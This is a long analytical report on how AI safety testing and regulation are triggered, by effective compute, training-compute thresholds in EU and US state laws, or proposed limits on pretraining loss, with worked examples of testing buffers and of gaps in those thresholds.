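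## Company safety rules triggered by effective compute

Even automated tests of dangerous skills take up staff time, and trials with people take months, so an AI company needs a rule for when to run them. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI both based that rule on effective compute, but both have since moved to other triggers.

### The first trigger clauses

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Anthropic promised to test for the next level's capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc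 improvements". It also promised to pause training if a model reached the warning level before the next level's security measures were ready.

The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Reasoning training counts under that definition, but the measure the policy suggested, test-set loss, would not reflect it.

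In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, OpenAI said it would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework did not define effective compute. It acknowledged that capabilities in different domains may improve at different rates, so its precautions applied when risk rose in any one of four categories. This guards against uneven progress once the tests have run, but the twofold rule still used one number for all domains to decide when to run them.

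### How steeply a capability can rise

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning below the level of capability that worried it. It aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, meaning a model would need six times as much effective compute to get from the warning level to the dangerous one.

The buffer has to be larger than the step between tests. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, and the next test comes after effective compute has quadrupled. The model then has a factor of 1.5 (6/4) left before it becomes dangerous, and training can continue within that margin while the new tests run. In general, the rule works only if

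D(s × E) − D(E) < H − W

D(E) is the dangerous capability at effective compute E, and s is the step between tests. W is the warning score, and H is the score at which a model becomes dangerous. In a single step, the capability must rise by less than the distance between the two scores. If it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, by g points for each tenfold increase, this becomes a limit on the slope:

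g < (H − W) / log₁₀ s

By the rough conversion from the LLaMA models, ten times the compute adds nine index points, so a sixfold buffer is 7.0 points wide. If models are tested at every fourfold increase in compute, the buffer is wide enough for a dangerous skill that rises by up to 11.6 points per tenfold increase, about 1.3 times as steeply as the evaluators assumed. If the skill rises faster, a model can be below the warning level at one test and dangerous by the next.

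That allowance is narrow. In the earlier example, where reasoning training raised the index by 10 and skill at exploiting software flaws by 40, that skill would rise 1.6 times as steeply as the index. With the same buffer, OpenAI's twofold steps would have allowed a slope 2.6 times as steep but required twice as many tests. Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling.

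The condition also depends on which score the evaluators use. By the same conversion, a fourfold increase in effective compute would raise the chance of completing the earlier 32-step attack from about 3% to about 32%. Success on individual steps would rise only from 90% to 97%, so a warning level based on individual steps would give earlier notice.

The buffer must also cover improvements that users make later. In AISI's cyber tests, a twentyfold larger token budget produced a gain equivalent to about 8 to 10 index points, even on the lower estimate. The whole sixfold buffer would not cover that gain unless the safety tests already allow such a budget.

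Anthropic could not show that its sixfold buffer was wide enough. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer, because it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

### The 2024 revision

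Anthropic's second version took effect on 15 October 2024. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company would "routinely" make a preliminary assessment, and run its full tests only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model did notably better on automated tests "in risk-relevant domains (defined as 4x or more in Effective Compute)".
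- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated." These methods include better prompts and scaffolds.

The second condition used calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for such improvements.

Anthropic explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Its latest round had still finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. The company also dropped the sixfold buffer because it did not think the science of evaluations was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, it would informally forecast how much results might improve before the next round.

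Measuring progress in risk-relevant domains was better than measuring a general loss because it could detect a jump in a dangerous skill. But Anthropic planned to combine several datasets, such as coding and science, into one weighted figure. If a new method brought a tenfold gain in coding and none in science, an equally weighted average on a logarithmic scale would be a 3.2-fold gain, too low to trigger full tests.

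The longer interval also allowed more untested progress. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute each year. If the fourfold clause counts only pretraining gains, the 2023 rule allowed almost a fourfold rise plus three months of later improvements before a test. The combined factor is 5.3 (4 × 3^0.25), which fits within the old buffer. Six months of later improvements would raise it to 6.9 (4 × 3^0.5), which exceeds the buffer.

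### A reasoning model built on an existing base

A company that follows Anthropic's clauses might fully test a model like GPT-4o in May 2024, then finish a reasoning model like o1-preview on the same base model in September.

| What the company counts | Change since the last full test | Are new tests due? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | None | No |
| All training compute | Less than 20% more | No |
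| Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training | 10 times | Yes |
| Time, under the 2023 clause | 4 months, with a limit of 3 | Yes |
| Time, under the 2024 clause | 4 months, with a limit of 6 | Not until November |

A tenfold gain is well over one fourfold step, so the 2023 rule would have required a test partway through the reasoning training. It also exceeds the sixfold buffer, so a model just below the warning level in May could be dangerous by September.

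Epoch AI did not publish its estimate until 2025, so the company would have had to estimate the gain itself. If it had chosen tests that gave a gain of 3, the compute clause would not have been triggered.

The 2024 wording supports either answer. The reasoning model would do much better on coding and science tests, which seems to meet the first condition. But Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining and use the six-month clause to cover fine-tuning. On that reading, the company could release the reasoning model two months before full tests were due, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, ordered them sooner. OpenAI's 2023 clause handles this case better if someone at the company recognises reasoning training as a major algorithmic breakthrough.

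### What replaced the compute triggers

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, ties testing mainly to deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. It also covers significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, and minor updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will choose a point during development to test it.

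OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often because advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, checked occasionally by slower, deeper investigations. Such advances also count against a trigger based on training compute, which could miss capabilities that need less training.

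Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, no longer requires tests at each fourfold rise in effective compute. It instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically.

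The policy's threshold for automated AI research still uses a form of effective compute to measure the speed of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grew threefold over some period, effective compute would grow ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would make it grow about 81-fold over the same period.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the rewrite that were broader than the choice of trigger. Its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and one company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A better trigger would not have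 solved this problem, because a trigger only determines when the tests begin.

### Compute, the calendar or release

Effective compute still has advantages as a trigger. Developers measure loss during training anyway, so the check adds almost no work. They also plan training runs in advance, so staff have time to prepare tests and safeguards. And a fixed multiple is hard to neglect, because the rule applies once the figure passes four, whether or not anyone thinks the new model is significantly more capable.

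The last advantage is weaker than it looks, because the developer estimates its own effective compute and can stop a training run just short of the multiple. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that a company could treat safety requirements as boxes to tick and defeat their purpose. But a vague standard has an enforcement problem too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new Risk Reports but points out that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

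Testing models on a fixed schedule catches gains from better scaffolds and larger token budgets even when the model itself has not changed, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has met a deadline. But a fixed schedule does not adjust to how fast models are improving. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective compute, including improvements after pretraining, was growing roughly 35-fold a year, or about sixfold every six months. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 35-fold in six months.

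Testing at release examines the finished model, after all its reasoning training, but it works best for dangers that depend on wide access. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, notes that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide deployment. A model that can act on its own, or whose weights a capable attacker might steal, can be dangerous before release.

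Some developers have therefore begun to monitor models continuously during training. The Frontier Model Forum describes light checks, such as perplexity or benchmark scores, that trigger fuller tests when the results depart from past patterns. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and fuller tests of a model near a threshold can take up to a couple of weeks. Partly trained models may do badly on tests they would pass after fine-tuning, so a low score early in training is weak evidence of safety. During reasoning training, the checks need to include cyber and biology tasks as well as perplexity.

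In a later report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests first using a compute threshold to identify which models to consider, then comparing those models with a reference model to see whether their relevant capabilities have materially changed. This saves work on small general models, but it can also exempt a model that has improved through later training. Anthropic's 2024 policy had the same weakness, because a model that met neither of the policy's conditions needed no further testing.

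Using the fourfold rule to add tests is safer than using it to skip them. A company could run short cyber and biology tests at fixed intervals through every stage of training, and start its full tests as soon as the scores or effective compute passed a set limit or a set time had passed. This would catch the reasoning model in the example even if the company's estimate of effective compute had not changed. Most of the extra work would be the short tests, which take days.

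## Laws that use training-compute thresholds

Regulators would struggle to check a company's estimate of how efficient its methods are, so laws on frontier AI set their thresholds in raw training compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below 10²⁶ FLOP.

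### Two thresholds and the duties they trigger

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had used that much compute at the time. President Trump later revoked the order, but three states have since adopted its number.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
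|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training runs and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
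| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as California's, plus independent audits | Enacted |

Exceeding the EU threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for a danger of very wide harm. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

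California's law is more rigid because only the legislature can change its definitions, though state officials must reassess them every year. The law reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from those that break it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

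New York's law originally applied to models that cost more than $100 million in compute and to smaller models distilled from large ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

### What counts towards the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al.) points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, but the laws count more. The EU Act counts all the compute a developer uses before deployment to make the model more capable. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

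| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reasoning training | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Longer thinking when people use the model | Does not count | Does not count |

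The EU and California laws both count reasoning training, but in the first reasoning models it added little to total compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If o1 took 20% more, its total was about 4.6 × 10²⁵. Both models are above the EU threshold and below California's, although o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP across all its training stages, is below both thresholds.

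Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model like GPT-4o, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dangerous changes can require far less compute than this limit. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on papers about hazardous biology, using about 0.05% of the original compute.

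### Why a fixed number becomes more lenient

These laws don't adjust for better methods, so a developer who stays just below 10²⁶ FLOP can build a more capable model each year. Suppose lawmakers chose 10²⁶ in October 2023 because they were worried about what a model trained with that much compute could do with the methods of the time. The table shows how much compute a developer would need for the same performance a little over three years later, under several estimates of algorithmic progress.

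| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in December 2026 | When 10²⁵ FLOP became enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not until February 2027 |
| 2.5 times (doubling every nine months) | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | April 2026 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | December 2025 |
| 10 times | 8 × 10²² FLOP | October 2024 |

At a threefold gain per year, a developer can now match the 2023 model with a thirtieth of the compute. Lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep it at the same level of capability. A single cut to 10²⁵ would make up for about two years of progress, and more time than that has already passed. The rate of progress is also uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess of 10 times a year implies a threshold 40 times lower than the threefold rate does, and that difference is much larger than any adjustment lawmakers are likely to make.

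Falling hardware costs, by contrast, let more developers reach 10²⁶. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the cost of a training run of that size could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Epoch AI expects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many more models than lawmakers intended and still miss models with the abilities that worried them.

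### Most 2026 Claude models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses (quoted in comments on *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). McCandlish was referring to "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and added that many used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

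The statement doesn't name the models. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that several Opus models used less, which would fit the word "most". An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is better documented. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic told him it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

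The consequences differ from law to law:

- In the EU, any of these models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP is still presumed to pose a systemic risk. A model that used less than a tenth of the American threshold would escape the presumption, but Anthropic hasn't said whether any did.
- In California, a model below 10²⁶ is not a frontier model, so the duties to publish a report on it and to report incidents involving it do not apply. If at least one Claude model used more than 10²⁶, Anthropic as a company still has to publish a safety framework.
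- New York's law will have the same gap when it takes effect, because it now uses California's wording.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside the rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. Missing such an incident is a serious failure for a law like this, because the state can't learn from incidents that nobody has to report.

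Adding up compute across successive versions of a model may bring some of them back under the law. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then releases three updates, each adding 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training to the version before. Under California's wording, the third update is a frontier model because its total is 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although no single stage reached the threshold. If the developer instead trained a new model to imitate a larger one, the larger model's compute would not count toward the new model's total. Nesov suspects that Anthropic has used both methods, so outsiders can't work out the legal total from the size of the latest training run.

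Kaplan goes further in an article on pretraining loss published the same day. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, but the developer would use much of it for experiments and synthetic data. If Kaplan is right, the next generation of larger models will not close the gap in the American laws.

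Anthropic has a stake in how regulators respond, but its position seems to go against its own interest. It called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

### Compute as a first filter

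*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as an initial filter that identifies models worth a closer look, and argues that compute alone should not determine which precautions a developer must take. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute doesn't measure danger, since supporters of thresholds never meant it to. Pistillo and colleagues also defend compute as an initial filter, adding that it is essential for training and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

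*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Transformer, described how a compute threshold could serve as a first filter. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators would impose restrictions only if the tests found any. Without the threshold, the essay argued, every start-up would have to pay for slow and expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no such risk. Other proposed filters, such as the number of users or the money spent, were less closely related to performance, and regulators could often apply them only after release.

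In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. In one of Hooker's examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B clearly outperforms Falcon 180B, an older and much larger model. Llama used about a fifth as much compute, estimated from the two models' sizes and training data.

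A defender of compute thresholds can reply that it is acceptable for a filter to catch some models that don't need testing. If Falcon were tested unnecessarily, its developer would lose some time and money, but nobody would be in danger. This is a fair reply about Falcon, but Hooker's example also includes an efficient small model that falls below the threshold. For that model, the defence depends on a factual claim that Transformer made explicitly, that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear first above the threshold.

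The filter argument was reasonable in 2024. McCandlish's statement shows that it no longer holds at 10²⁶, since some models that advanced the frontier used less compute. It could still hold at 10²⁵, where the filter would catch GPT-4o, o1 and probably many of the Claude models in question. The argument therefore supports a threshold that regulators can move, and Pistillo and colleagues say that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. The EU has such a mechanism. California's annual review is much weaker because the legislature has to act on it.

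Hooker's preferred fix is a threshold that moves with the field so that it always covers the leading models. The EU Act already has a version of this idea, since it defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models instead of a fixed number. A moving threshold keeps the number of regulated models small, but it is poorly suited to dangers that stay the same as the frontier advances. GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits even though it was six or seven months behind the best closed models on cyber. A rule that covers only the leading models might exempt it, even though attackers could still use it.

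### Three problems with the count

In its joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI described three ways in which the count misses what makes a model capable.

Some kinds of training improve a model's capabilities more per operation than others. Reasoning training made o1 far better than GPT-4o, whereas spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Lawmakers could in principle give reasoning training a heavier weight, but the right weight would depend on the task, since reasoning training brought only small gains in personal writing.

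This problem partly goes away as reasoning training uses more compute. If a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses a tenth as much for reasoning training, the total is 5.5 × 10²⁵. Increasing reasoning training tenfold raises the total to 10²⁶ with no change in pretraining. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. But McCandlish's totals include reinforcement learning and are still below 10²⁶, so this growth has not brought most Claude models over the threshold.

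The second problem is compute used indirectly to develop a model, such as to generate synthetic data, train the reward models that grade its answers, or train a larger "teacher" model for it to imitate. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case. A regulator could add such compute to the total, as the EU does for synthetic data, and an increase of a quarter would seldom push a model over the threshold.

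Teacher models matter much more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could train a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a student with 9 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU threshold. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would solve this, but it would also add all of a huge teacher's compute to the total for a tiny model that had learned very little from it. New York's original approach avoided this calculation by covering distilled models directly, but lawmakers dropped it.

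The last problem is that tools and longer thinking improve a model after training ends. Tests of models above the threshold can account for this if they include good tools and a large token budget. Models below it don't have to be tested, so the threshold needs to be low enough to leave a margin. AISI's cyber results suggest that this margin should cover at least six to eight months of progress.

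Epoch AI suggests that laws keep using compute but combine it with other evidence. It warns that raising or lowering the compute threshold will probably not be enough. Changing the threshold can correct for steady progress in pretraining, but not for a new kind of training whose effects nobody has measured.

### Two models withdrawn without a threshold

In June 2026 the US government acted against two particular models without using a compute threshold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and suspended both on 12 June (Willison, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the government had issued an export-control directive that day blocking non-US citizens' access to the models. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

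The directive came within three days of release and did not require agreement on how to count training compute. It also took both models off the market. Crossing the American thresholds would not have done that, even with a perfect compute count, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish information and report incidents. An executive order from earlier in June had created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release.

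But a case-by-case order gives other developers little guidance. If a law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company can tell before training whether the rule will apply. When the government instead blocks two named models, other companies have to guess which capability caused the concern and whether their next models have it. Such an order also doesn't cover similar models from other companies.

The case is weak evidence against compute thresholds, since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 may well have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But it does show that the government didn't treat total compute as the relevant fact when it wanted to stop a model quickly.

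### Lower thresholds, company size and capability tests

The simplest change is to lower the threshold. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced AB 1, which would reduce the state's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and put independent evaluators inside the companies (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). A lower threshold would ordinarily burden many small developers, but California's $500 million revenue test would still protect them from the strictest duties. The change would probably cover many of the models in McCandlish's disclosure. But if training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2027 would be as capable as one that takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

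A threshold that applies to a whole company would not depend on the compute used for one model. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several such thresholds alongside 10²⁶ FLOP, including $500 million a year in AI research spending and a valuation above $10 billion. The leading developers are far above these levels. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. Such a company would remain under the law however efficiently it trained its models.

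Spending also reflects the experiments that Kaplan describes better than the compute used in a single training run does. SB 27, another California bill introduced on 7 December, would apply this idea by limiting the share of a developer's compute that goes into AI research. The weakness of any company-level threshold is that it can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A start-up that distils a strong model and releases the weights might have little revenue and modest spending, but that would not reduce the harm.

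Only capability tests deal with that case directly. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and update the definition regularly. Transformer objected that testing every model would ruin start-ups. That objection is less convincing for automated cyber tests than it was in 2024. AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so a set of 100 tasks would cost around $1,000 to run, not counting the staff who build and check it. Trials that measure how much models help human participants with biological tasks are still slow and expensive, so a first filter makes sense for those.

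A law could also combine the three approaches, covering any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, any model from a developer that spends above a set amount, and any other model that reaches a set score on short, cheap tests. Some versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a clause like the last of these, covering models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. The vaguer the comparison, the more easily a developer can argue that its model isn't covered, so the law would need to name the tests and the conditions for running them.

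California has begun to move towards wider testing. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include independent safety tests at every stage of training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

Congress could stop these changes. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the state laws into federal law and then bar states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress did that and kept the 10²⁶ figure, California could no longer lower its threshold, and each gain in training efficiency would let developers train more capable models without coming under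 the law, until Congress acted again.

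## The 2026 proposal to limit pretraining loss

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that his call left open how they would measure their pace. Two months later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss. Laboratories would agree on a series of loss limits, and no laboratory would train past the next limit until it could monitor its models well enough. Such limits would restrict training itself, unlike the compute thresholds in California and New York.

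### Pachocki's argument

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that the techniques developers use to give models particular abilities mostly harness intelligence already created by a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He calls this training a compressor because prediction and compression are equivalent. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a computer can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make a smaller file. On this view, loss measures how much ability a base model has, and reasoning training and tools determine how much of that ability people can use.

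Under the commitment Kaplan describes in his reply, each laboratory would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The other measurements matter because much of the criticism has been about loss on its own.

OpenAI measures loss on its own source code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the codebase a very good test because it "is not out there", so a model can't have memorised it. The staff joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

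### OpenAI's record

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values that Pachocki published:

| Log-perplexity (loss) | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
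| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", still to come |

The middle column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens that came next. This figure rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and models that can produce new mathematics. Limits on loss would therefore have to be set very precisely, and small errors in measuring it would matter.

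The improvement was also very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, although the larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

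### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

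METR called the acceleration very striking. The standard equation for loss predicts a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in parameters or data lowers loss by less than the one before. A sustained faster fall in loss would require much faster growth in compute, much better methods, or both.

The rate matters greatly to anyone setting limits. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities, would take about five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. Pachocki warns that a rush of advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

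In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous gw offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five to six months later, enough time for another very large training run. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then used computing power it had been unable to use well before. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming to be certain of it, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

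OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by about autumn 2026, an average of roughly 0.043 a year. That is twice METR's earlier rate but less than a third of its later one. If OpenAI was catching up after a stall, the rate should return to about the average, and loss should reach about 0.72 a year later. If the new rate lasts, loss should reach about 0.60.

Anthropic's loss curve gives gw some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that never stalled would have no catching up to do, so the decline in its loss should accelerate less. But Anthropic's decline still seems to have accelerated, which a stall at OpenAI can't explain.

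### Breaks that do not match

If loss measured the ability that later methods harness, a sharp fall in loss should be visible in measures of general capability. METR expected this too, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in trend in early 2026.

Capabilities have also accelerated without a matching drop in loss. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. nostalgebraist traced that acceleration to OpenAI's own models, so the mismatch can't come from comparing one company's loss with another company's scores.

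The missing effect is surprisingly large. GPT-4.5 scores about 8 ECI points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss is 0.028 lower. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 45 points a year, three times the index's recent pace. OpenAI's score rose by about 8 points between GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. One pair of models is weak evidence for the ratio, and lower loss may help less as models improve, but even a third of that effect should have been visible.

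One explanation, which METR researchers proposed in a note on 5 December, is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This skill raises benchmark scores even when the base model's loss barely changes. OpenAI may have improved mainly at using tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly at pretraining in 2026. METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. If the researchers are right, a limit on loss would restrict only one of two ways to make a model more capable.

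### Whether loss predicts a dangerous capability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, objected that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's scale. The link between 0.76 and new mathematics, for example, became clear only after a model with that loss had produced the results. Pachocki named no capability in his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, so a laboratory can't tell from it whether to prepare for autonomous cyberattacks, better biological design or AI systems that can take over its research.

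A company could gain an important skill without seeing any unusual change in its loss curve, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of them routine. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on recognising a subtle security flaw, and the old model gives the correct token a 1% probability while a new model gives it 90%. Average loss falls by only 0.00045 (ln 90 / 10,000), about a week's progress at the old rate.

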